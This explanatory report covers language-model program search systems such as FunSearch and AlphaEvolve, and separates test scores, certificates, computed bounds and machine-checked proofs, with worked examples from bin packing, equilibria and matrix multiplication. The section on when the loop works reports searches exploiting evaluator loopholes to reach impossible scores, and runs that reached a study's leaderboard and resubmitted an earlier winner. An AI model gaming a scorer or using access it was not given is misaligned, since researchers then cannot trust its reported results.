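# Language models that search for new algorithms, and the guarantees those algorithms carry

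## What counts as a guarantee for an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem on a computer. People designed nearly all the algorithms in everyday use, and they have proved limits on how badly many of them can perform. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to propose new ones. These models can write a plausible program in seconds, but it is often wrong, so other software has to run, measure or check each proposal. The result may be an average over a few test files or a theorem about every possible input. Two small examples introduce the computer science terms needed to distinguish these kinds of result.

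### Packing items into bins

*CS 583* (Chekuri, 2018), a set of university lecture notes, defines a *problem* as an infinite collection of inputs. Computer scientists often call each input an "instance". In bin packing, an input is a bin capacity and a list of item sizes, and the aim is to fit all the items into as few bins as possible. In the *online* version, the items arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must place each one permanently before the next arrives.

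First-fit is a bin-packing rule that puts each item into the earliest bin with room for it. Given bins of capacity 10 and items of sizes 4, 4, 6 and 6, in that order, it puts both 4s in the first bin, which leaves no room for a 6. The two 6s don't fit together either, so each opens a new bin, and first-fit uses three in total. The optimum is two bins, each holding a 4 and a 6, since the items add up to 20 and no packing can use fewer. First-fit therefore uses 1.5 times as many bins as the optimum on this input.

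The *approximation ratio* of an algorithm is the largest such ratio over all inputs, so this one input shows only that first-fit's ratio is at least 1.5. The exact value is 1.7. Dósa and Sgall proved that first-fit never uses more than 1.7 times the optimal number of bins, rounded down, according to *A Tight 2-Approximation Algorithm for the Bin Packing Problem with Setups* (Baldacci, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2025). When the optimum is 2 bins, first-fit therefore uses at most 3, so no list that fits into two bins is worse for it than 4, 4, 6, 6. A *worst-case guarantee* is a proved statement of this kind about an algorithm's result or running time on every input.

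An algorithm that tried every possible packing would have a ratio of 1, but it would take far too long. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 60, a procedure with 60² steps needs 3,600 of them, while one with 2⁶⁰ steps would run for more than 36 years at a billion steps a second. "Efficient" usually means polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for bin packing has a ratio below 3/2. (P = NP would mean that a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, which few experts expect.) An algorithm with a ratio below 3/2 could never use three bins when two are enough, so it would decide whether a list fits into two bins, which is already one of the hard problems in NP.

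"Tight" can therefore mean two things. A bound is tight *for an algorithm* if no smaller bound holds for that algorithm, as with 1.7 for first-fit. It is tight *for the problem* if no efficient algorithm can have a smaller one. First-fit decreasing, which sorts the items from largest to smallest before packing them, has a ratio of exactly 3/2, so its bound is tight in both senses. It also packs the example into two bins. But sorting requires the whole list in advance, which an online algorithm doesn't have. Any fixed online rule has a ratio of at least 1.5, however much computing time it uses. If it puts the two 4s in separate bins, the list can end there, and the rule has used two bins where one would do. If it puts them together, two 6s can follow, and the rule needs three bins where two would do. An input built like this to make an algorithm do badly is called an *adversarial instance*.

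In this report, a *heuristic* is an algorithm that does well in tests but has no proved bound on how badly it can do. Chekuri uses the word more loosely, for almost any practical method. A heuristic isn't necessarily worse in practice. According to Chekuri, one disadvantage of worst-case analysis is that it can lead people to overlook methods that are practical or do well on average.

Another measure is the *additive error*, the difference between an answer's value and the optimum. Chekuri's example is colouring a map-like network so that neighbours differ. Four colours always suffice, and an efficient test shows whether two do, so an algorithm can always come within one colour of the best, even though deciding whether three are enough is hard. For many problems an additive guarantee is hopeless because the inputs can be rescaled. If an algorithm could always find a delivery route within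 5 km of the shortest, one could multiply all distances by a million and solve that version, and the error on the original route would be at most 5 mm. An additive error means something only when the problem fixes the scale, as the next example does.

### Two players and two tables of payoffs

A *bimatrix game* has two players and two tables, one listing the row player's payoffs and the other the column player's, all between 0 and 1. The game below combines the two tables, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

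| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.2, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.3 |
| **Bottom** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.9 |

A player may choose at random, and what counts then is the average payoff. Suppose the row player tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom, and the column player always plays Left. The row player gets ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5 on average. Against Left, Bottom alone would bring 0.8, so the row player could gain 0.3 by switching. The column player gets ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, while Right would bring ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.6, a possible gain of 0.1. (There is no need to try random switches as well, since a mixture earns the average of its parts and can't beat the best of them.)

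These possible gains are the players' *regrets*. A player's regret is the most they could gain by changing strategy while the other player keeps theirs. A pair of strategies is an *ε-approximate Nash equilibrium* if neither regret exceeds ε. Here the larger regret is 0.3, so the pair is a 0.3-approximate equilibrium. If the column player also tossed a coin, the regrets would fall to 0 and 0.05. A pair with no regret is an exact Nash equilibrium. Every such game has one, so the best achievable regret is always zero. The error has to be additive because a ratio to zero is undefined.

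Researchers have strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm finds exact equilibria in all bimatrix games, so they look for algorithms that guarantee a small ε. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published a simple one in 2006. It starts with any row, say Top, and finds the column player's best reply, which is Left. It then finds the row player's best reply to Left, which is Bottom. The row player plays Top and Bottom with equal probability, and the column player plays Left. In the table above, this is the pair whose regrets were 0.3 and 0.1.

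That algorithm has a guarantee of 0.5, which is tight. If the row player's 0.2 in the table becomes 0 and the 0.8 becomes 1, the same steps lead to the same pair, but the row player now earns 0.5 where 1 was available. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives an algorithm with a guarantee of about 0.30954, plus an error that the user can make as small as desired by running the algorithm longer. Someone who had tried only the first table would have measured 0.3 for the 2006 algorithm and might have thought it the better of the two, but that result is for one game, while the 0.30954 guarantee holds for every bimatrix game, with tables of any size.

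### Existence claims and universal claims

An *existence claim* is a claim that some particular object exists. Once somebody produces the object, a single check proves the claim, no matter how the object was found. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes an early case. Their system, FunSearch, found 512 vectors, each a row of eight digits from 0 to 2, such that no three of them add up to zero in every position (in arithmetic where 3 counts as 0). This set was larger than any that mathematicians had known. A computer can quickly check all of the roughly 22 million ways to pick three of the vectors, so nobody needs to trust the language model.

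A *universal claim* covers every input. "First-fit uses three bins on 4, 4, 6, 6" is an existence claim because it gives an input on which the rule does badly. "First-fit never uses more than 1.7 times the optimum" is universal, so it can't be proved by testing any number of good inputs, though one bad input would refute it. Li, Li and Deng (2025), in *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use this distinction to sort earlier AI discoveries, and count even an algorithm for multiplying matrices of one fixed size as an "existential" result. They consider it harder to find a general algorithm and prove its guarantee over infinitely many inputs.

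Edsger Dijkstra said in his Turing Award lecture (ACM, 1972) that tests are good at showing that bugs are present but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that there are exceptions. If the number of inputs is finite, one can try them all. With bins of capacity 10, whole-number item sizes and at most four items, there are only 11,110 possible lists, and a laptop could settle any claim about first-fit on those. But there are 10²⁰ lists of exactly twenty items, and the problem sets no limit on length.

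A proof gets around this by reasoning about what all inputs have in common. For instance, a few lines are enough to prove that first-fit never uses more than twice the optimal number of bins. First-fit opens a new bin only when an item doesn't fit in any earlier bin, so any two bins together hold more than one bin's capacity, and at most one bin can be half full or less. If first-fit used *k* bins, the items therefore add up to more than (*k* − 1)/2 full bins. The optimum must also be larger than (*k* − 1)/2, and since *k* and the optimum are whole numbers, *k* is at most twice the optimum. The argument holds for any number of items. Proving the tighter bound of 1.7 times the optimum takes much more work.

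### Four kinds of evidence

Three kinds of software come up repeatedly below. A language model writes candidate algorithms, and sometimes proofs, with no guarantee that they are correct. A *symbolic compiler* turns an algorithm's text into a mathematical problem whose solution bounds the algorithm's worst case. A *proof checker*, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Together with ordinary testing, these tools supply four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: a score on test inputs, a certificate for one input, a bound computed for all inputs, and a machine-checked proof.

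The score is the usual feedback in *program search*. In this loop, a language model writes programs, code called an *evaluator* runs each one and returns a score, an error or a proved bound, and the model gets the good programs back to improve on. For bin packing, FunSearch's evaluator counted the bins that a candidate used on each test list and combined the counts into one score, for example by taking the mean. How informative the score is depends on the lists. First-fit packs the same four items perfectly into two bins when they arrive in the order 6, 6, 4, 4. A test set that included that list but not 4, 4, 6, 6 would make first-fit look optimal.

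A *certificate* is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the answer for one input. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how LEDA, a software library, adopted the idea. In 1991 LEDA added a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and its developers tested the program on a small number of networks. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had rejected, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. It took them days to find the bug. They then changed the program to give a drawing with every yes and, with every no, a piece of the network built on one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings. The program may still give a wrong answer, but the user can now catch it on any input. Certificates are easy to get in the running examples. The two-bin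 packing together with the total of 20 proves that 2 is the optimum, and anyone with a pair of strategies and the payoff tables can compute ε.

A computed bound covers every input. LegoNE, a symbolic compiler that Li and colleagues built for equilibrium algorithms, computes such bounds for algorithms that combine *building blocks*, ready-made operations such as "find a best reply" whose mathematical properties people have written down for the compiler. The bound can be too pessimistic, because the compiler uses only some of the facts about games. It can't be too optimistic, provided that the written properties are correct and that the compiler and its numerical solver work correctly.

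A machine-checked proof reduces the code that must be trusted to a small kernel that checks each step. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), it therefore doesn't matter how unreliable an AI's search for a proof is, as long as the kernel accepts the result. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, described an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

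Most of the remaining trust rests on the *specification*, the formal statement of what the program must do. The statement of the zlib theorem covers only data of less than a gigabyte, and it does not require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a pair of programs that merely copied their input would satisfy it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but a person still has to judge whether it is the intended statement. For an equilibrium algorithm, that means reading the formal definitions of regret and payoff and checking that "every game" in the theorem really means every game.

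## How a language model searches for programs

Before a program search can start, a person has to write an evaluator and a first program for the language model to improve. In FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system of 2023, the first program was usually a skeleton. People wrote all the routine code and left one small function for the model to rewrite. For online bin packing, the skeleton looks roughly like this:

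```
def pack(items, capacity):
    for item in items:
        options = open bins with room for the item, plus one new bin
        put the item into the option with the highest priority(item, room)
    return number of bins used

def priority(item, room):        # the model rewrites only this function
    return -room
```

Here `room` is the space left in a bin before the item goes in. The first version of `priority` gives fuller bins a higher number, so each item goes into the fullest bin that can take it. This is the best-fit rule, a close relative of first-fit, and FunSearch's bin-packing search started from it. Every rewrite of `priority` that runs produces a valid packing, because the skeleton passes it only bins with enough room, but a bad rewrite can use more bins than necessary.

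Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a skeleton usually improves the results, even though it limits what the search can find. Without one, the model also has to reproduce code that people already know how to write, and any mistake in that code ruins the whole program.

### One turn of the loop

FunSearch's loop, slightly simplified, is short enough to write out:

```
store = several "islands", each holding a copy of the first program
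repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick an island at random
    pick two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code
    ask the model for a third version, showing it these two
    run the new program on every test input, with time and memory limits
    if its outputs are valid, add it and its scores to the same island
    every four hours, empty the worse half of the islands and restart
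        each one from the best program of a surviving island
```

The prompt contains the two chosen functions, named version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by only the first line of a version 2. The model then writes the body of version 2. Prompts with two functions worked better than prompts with one, and adding more helped little.

Suppose the test inputs are the lists 4, 4, 6, 6 and 3, 3, 3, with bins of capacity 10, and the model proposes a new last line for `priority`:

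```
    return 100 if room == item else room
```

This rule puts an item in an open bin only if it fills the remaining space exactly, and otherwise opens a new bin. It packs the first list into two bins, where best fit needs three, but it uses three bins for the second list, where best fit needs one. If the score is the negative of the average number of bins, best fit scores −2 and the new rule −2.5. FunSearch would still keep the new rule, because within each island it groups programs by their scores on the individual inputs. A program that does well where the others do badly therefore gets its own group.

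To choose a program, FunSearch first draws a group. Group *i*, with average score *s*ᵢ, has probability

P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / T),

where the "temperature" T sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. At T = 0.5, best fit's group would be 2.7 times as likely as the new rule's, and at T = 0.1 about 148 times as likely. T falls steadily as an island fills up, then jumps back to its starting value and falls again, so the search alternates between trying weaker programs and refining the best ones. Inside a group, shorter programs are more likely.

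The islands serve the same purpose on a larger scale. A single population can get stuck when small changes to its best programs no longer help, but separate populations rarely all get stuck in the same place. Even so, much depends on luck. Every FunSearch run on bin packing beat the rules it was compared with, but only 4 of 140 runs found the set of 512 vectors described earlier.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

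In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), which kept the loop and expanded nearly every part of it.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | one Python function of 10 to 20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Model | Codey, a fast model for code; larger models brought no benefit | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro; better models gave better results |
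| Programs sampled | about a million | thousands |
| One evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines at once |
| Scores | one | one or several |
| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs with their results, instructions and literature |

For long files, AlphaEvolve's model writes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to replace it with. The evaluator can test programs in stages, running the tests that need more computation only on programs that pass the earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result on the one measure they cared about. They guess that programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples.

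AlphaEvolve's store combines islands with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by some feature and keeps good ones in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names program length and code complexity as example features. Sorting by length means a long program doesn't have to compete directly with a short one.

The biggest change from FunSearch is that most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results came from programs that search for an object. FunSearch's programs built an object directly, for instance by ranking vectors for inclusion in a set. Each search program is given the best object found so far and a fixed time, say 100 or 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best object it produces in that time. Calling a language model is slow compared with checking one candidate object, so it is more efficient for each call to produce a program that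 checks millions of them. The final object often comes from a chain of such programs, in which the early ones make large gains and the later ones make small refinements.

These search programs are tools for finding one object, and only the object matters afterwards. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "search mode" and distinguishes it from a "generalizer mode", in which the program must solve the problem for any size *n*. Only the generalizer mode yields a candidate for a general algorithm, but the evaluator tests that candidate only on a finite range of sizes.

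AlphaEvolve's code is closed, but several groups have built similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 when all three had the same budget.

### How much the loop adds to the model

A language model can write a decent bin-packing rule without a search loop, which raises the question of what the loop and the rest of the system contribute. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their system. In one variant, the model received the same initial program every time and never saw its own earlier successes. With the same computing budget, this variant did clearly worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem. Removing each of the other parts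 they tested, such as the background material in the prompt or the larger model, also made the results worse.

AlphaEvolve does better than AlphaEvolve with a piece missing, but that doesn't show that a much simpler design would do worse. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two such designs. Independent sampling generates many programs from the same prompt and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, picks a few at random from the programs that ran without error, and includes them in the prompt for the next batch. It never selects for high scores, and it has no islands or cells.

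They compared both with purpose-built systems in four areas, giving each side the same budget.

| Task | Budget | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | independent sampling at least as good on 4 of 9, sequential on 6 of 9 |
| Ten hard optimization tasks | 50 programs per task | ShinkaEvolve | both better on 8 of 10 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE, a system built for such competitions | independent sampling better on 2 of 10, sequential on 6 of 10 |
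| Programs that combine several model calls to answer maths questions | about 50 tested programs | ADAS and ShinkaEvolve | no clear difference between independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve |

On the mathematical problems, sampling was also faster than ShinkaEvolve, taking one to three hours per problem instead of about ten, because many samples can run at once.

Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published figures on four of the nine bounds, probably with less money and less expert advice. But it fell far short on the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, both sampling methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, one more than the previous record. Nobody outside Google knows how much of that gap came from the loop and how much from the budget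 or the prompt. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so a difference of one or two problems out of nine means little.

Their more useful finding is that the prompt and the formulation of the problem did make a difference. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known value in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a bare description of the problem. On a problem from Fourier analysis, where the aim was to lower a bound, AlphaEvolve and every method they tested lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. The people who write the evaluator usually choose the class of functions, and the loop never changes it.

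Work with a larger budget gives some support for this. Gideoni and colleagues cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems.

Some systems, however, add structure to the loop and report gains. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEAEVO* that a store of programs and scores doesn't show whether ten programs are ten ideas or ten versions of one. In their system, SeaEvo, the model writes a short description of its strategy before writing the program, and the store keeps both. Software sorts the descriptions into five clusters by meaning. For each new attempt, the model sees the current program and two earlier strategies, one from the same cluster and one from another. Where test cases are available, SeaEvo picks strategies whose programs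 solved cases that the current program fails. The prompt includes only the descriptions and scores of these strategies, which makes this part ten to a hundred times shorter than it would be with their code. Every ten rounds, the model also summarizes which kinds of strategy are still improving, which have stalled and which haven't been tried.

SeaEvo plugs into existing systems without changing their selection or scoring, so comparing a system with and without it is a fair test of the stored strategies. It improved OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in most settings, by 20.6% on average over four tasks in computer systems. Each setting had only three runs, and the main comparisons were with other evolutionary systems, so they don't show whether plain sampling would have done as well.

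Smith, an independent researcher, set out in *The Little Scientist* (2026) to show that a model should search the way a scientist does, but found evidence against the idea. The model wrote down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each change to the program, then compared the prediction with the result. When progress stalled, a second copy of the model suggested a different way of looking at the problem. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The search produced a program that outscored STREME, a standard tool, by 0.842 to 0.803 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and ran eleven times faster.

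Smith then registered a plan in advance to test the method's components, with ten runs of each variant. The baseline was the best of fifteen independent attempts by the same model, since a run of the loop also had fifteen tries. The best of the fifteen attempts scored 0.846 on average, compared with 0.794 for the full scientific method, which used about 111 million tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) against about 15 million for the baseline. In the variants that made predictions, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the variant, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic.

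One variant, a minimal loop whose prompt held only the problem, the rules for submitting a program, a starting program and the last attempt, clearly beat independent attempts, scoring 0.890. This advantage disappeared on 53 sets of real genomic data that the search hadn't used, where the loop's best program scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt 0.876. CodeEvolve, which Smith ran unmodified, scored 0.862, the same as OpenEvolve. A CodeEvolve run with extra text that reframed the problem got the highest score on these data, 0.882, but repeat runs didn't reproduce it.

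Smith concludes that such systems mostly sample and recombine what the model learned in training. Smith tested only one task and one model, GLM-4.7, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and allows that loops might help on other problems. A narrower conclusion fits Gideoni and colleagues' results well. Showing the model its earlier attempts helps on some tasks, mostly by making a good result more reliable, but there is little evidence so far that elaborate rules for storing and choosing programs add much more. Much of these systems' success comes from the model and from how people set up the problem.

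### When the loop works

Romera-Paredes and colleagues listed what FunSearch needed: an evaluator that runs quickly, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton with one part to rewrite. AlphaEvolve can use slower evaluators and rewrite more than one part of a program, but it still needs a score that reflects small improvements. Experience has shown that the evaluator must also make it hard for a program to score well without solving the problem.

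Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures along with the successes. In most cases it rediscovered the best known construction, and in several it found a better one. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one of the easier problems, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in total.

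A graded score helped the search on a problem that asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the touching cylinders gives a nearly right arrangement no better a score than a hopeless one. A score based on the distances between the cylinders improves with each small step, and it made the search faster and more successful. A yes or no from a proof checker has the same weakness as the count, and in 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope for that reason.

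Many of the failures came from missing knowledge. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. A constant measures how small such sets can be, and the lowest value known was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat that on its own, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a known family called Singer difference sets. In another problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction of a certain size after the researchers told it that one was possible. It also did much better when used by a specialist in the problem than by a non-specialist. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. That is much longer than a few hours, probably because most things are harder to score than mathematical objects.

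AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode also had trouble, for example on a problem that asks for *n* thin triangles, pointing in different directions, that overlap so much that together they cover very little area. Its first general programs fell behind a known construction as *n* grew. Given that construction as a hint, it wrote programs that also handled values of *n* that aren't powers of 2, but their quality dropped sharply just after each power of 2. An average over a range of sizes had hidden these drops, but the researchers noticed them in a plot and changed the prompt.

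A search that has levelled off hasn't necessarily reached a limit. On a problem about how flat a certain kind of curve can be, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 by a different method. Georgiev and colleagues ran their search for some hours longer and got 0.961.

Some programs score well by exploiting the evaluator, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". The clearest case was the first problem they tried, which asks for a function that makes a certain integral large. Their evaluator estimated the integral numerically from the function's values at a finite number of points, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every time, it eventually found a wildly irregular function for which the estimate was so wrong that the score was higher than is mathematically possible. The researchers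 say that on a second try they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a setup that worked on similar problems.

A related loophole exists when a condition must hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points. For example, a function can be positive at 0, 1, 2 and 3 but negative at 1.5. This is the gap between testing and proof described in the previous section. An ordinary programmer's bug escapes the tests by accident, but a loop that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scorers will select for such bugs if they raise the score.

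Smith's experiments show how far this can go without any impossible scores. In one run, the program's score on the training problems kept rising, while its score on the real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Programs that ended near the top of the training scale scored about 0.6 on the real data, or found no patterns in it at all. This can also happen without the loop. In one of Smith's two pools of independent attempts, picking the best scorer from more attempts led to a worse program on the real data, because a large enough draw was likely to include a program that did well only on the training problems. Two other runs gained access to the study's leaderboard and handed in identical copies of an earlier winner, so Smith threw out all 36 runs from that period.

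Random noise in the score has a similar effect. When Gideoni and colleagues searched for programs that answer maths questions, the winning programs scored more than ten percentage points lower on a fresh set of questions than on the questions used to select them. Simple voting over repeated answers dropped only about five points and outscored every winning program on the fresh set. Each program was selected on about a hundred graded answers, so the top scorer often came first by luck. Gideoni and colleagues propose retesting the best fifth of the programs on more questions before choosing one, which requires about half as much testing as evaluating every program thoroughly.

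New tests catch programs that have adapted to the old ones, but they still cover only a sample of the possible inputs. For some problems, the evaluator can check the object exactly. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply small matrices, the evaluator rounded every number in the candidate to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so rounding error could not affect the result. For the 593 balls in 11 dimensions, it added up the overlaps between the balls. A total below about 10⁻²⁰ was enough to prove, by a simple mathematical argument, that a slightly adjusted arrangement has no overlaps.

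## Small constructions that yield theorems for every input size

Checking a finite object exactly proves a claim about that object alone. For some problems, however, mathematicians have proved *lifting theorems*, which have the form "if a small object with these properties exists, then this bound holds for every input size". The search then only has to find the small object.

### Multiplying matrices in blocks

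To multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), one pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the paired entries and adds up the results. For 2-by-2 matrices this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Strassen published a scheme with seven:

```
p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)            p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22            p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11            p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
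p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6         c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                   c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3
```

Multiplying out p1 + p2 gives a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct entry, and the other three entries work out the same way. The scheme uses 18 additions and subtractions where the usual method uses four, so it saves little on a single pair of small matrices.

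The saving grows with the size of the matrices. The scheme still works when the a's and b's are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters, because the a's are on the left and the b's on the right in every product, and none of the cancellations swaps them. To multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, an algorithm can cut each into four blocks, apply the seven products to the blocks, and compute each of those products the same way, reaching single numbers after ten levels. That takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, instead of 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion. The additions come to about six times 7¹⁰, because each level has seven times as many products as the one above it, on blocks with a quarter of the entries.

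By the same argument, any such scheme that multiplies *m*-by-*m* matrices with *r* multiplications, where *r* is more than *m*², gives an algorithm that multiplies *n*-by-*n* matrices in at most a constant times *n*^(log_m *r*) operations, for every *n*. Strassen's scheme gives the exponent log₂ 7, about 2.807. With two levels of recursion, it multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications, which gives the same exponent. AlphaEvolve's scheme from 2025 needs 48, which lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, about 2.792. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, AlphaEvolve's scheme takes 12.2 billion multiplications and Strassen's takes 13.8 billion.

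The condition about order excludes some cheaper schemes. Novikov and colleagues point out that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for 4-by-4 matrices, but nobody can apply them recursively. One trick of this kind is the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂,

which saves work because an algorithm can reuse a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ for several entries. It holds for numbers but fails for blocks, where b₂b₁ and b₁b₂ usually differ.

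### Checking a scheme, and changing its numbers

A 4-by-4 scheme with 48 multiplications is a list of 48 products. Each has 16 coefficients for the entries of the first matrix, 16 for the entries of the second, and 16 that determine how the product enters the result. The scheme is correct for all 4-by-4 matrices if every term a·b, with a from the first matrix and b from the second, has the right total coefficient, 1 or 0, in each entry of the result. This gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check exactly in a moment.

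To find the 48 products, AlphaEvolve rewrote a numerical program that starts from random coefficients and adjusts them to reduce the errors in these equations. The evaluator scored each program by the fewest multiplications it reached and by the share of random starts that reached that number. Rounding then turned nearly correct coefficients into exact ones.

The scheme's coefficients include complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. The scheme also works for real matrices, but the intermediate results become complex, which increases the amount of arithmetic by a constant factor. Before 2025, Fawzi and colleagues had found a scheme with only 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

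Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme. They used the fact that for any invertible matrices U, V and W, the product (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) equals U⁻¹(AB)W, so one can transform A and B, apply the scheme and undo the transformation. Including these steps in the coefficients gives a new scheme that also uses 48 multiplications. All 48 products in AlphaEvolve's scheme come from two of them by symmetry, so they only needed to find U, V and W that made those two products and four symmetries rational. The new scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2. They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

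| Scheme | Multiplications | Numbers it works for | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, 2-by-2 | 8 | all | 3 |
| Strassen, 2-by-2 | 7 | all | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve, 4-by-4 | 48 | complex numbers, including the reals | 2.792 |
| Dumas and colleagues, 4-by-4 | 48 | any that allow division by 2 | 2.792 |
| Fawzi and colleagues, 4-by-4 | 47 | only where 1 + 1 = 0 | 2.777 |

The exponent leaves out the constant factor, which can matter more in practice. The first rational version needs about 10.84·*n*^2.792 operations, while a well-known variant of Strassen's scheme needs about 6·*n*^2.807. By these leading terms alone, the new scheme is faster only for matrices with more than 10¹⁷ rows. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) cut the operations other than multiplications from 315 to 204, which lowers the constant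 to 7.375 and the break-even point to about a million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices to a more convenient form, the constants are 5.67 for the new scheme and 5 for the Strassen variant, and the break-even point is around 4,500 rows.

AlphaEvolve improved schemes for 14 formats, most of them rectangular. A rectangular scheme also yields an algorithm for every input size, because it can be combined with two rotated copies of itself into a scheme for square matrices. The resulting exponent is 3·log *r* / log(*mnp*), which is lower than Strassen's for only three of the 14 formats. These are the 4-by-4 scheme and the schemes for multiplying a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-6 or a 4-by-7 matrix. Language models aren't essential to this kind of search. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, 2025) improved about thirty formats with a method that moves from one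 correct scheme to another by small rewriting steps.

For 3-by-3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known count of 23 multiplications. A scheme would need 21 or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses an exhaustive computer search to rule out 22 or fewer in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so no 3-by-3 scheme can beat Strassen's exponent there.

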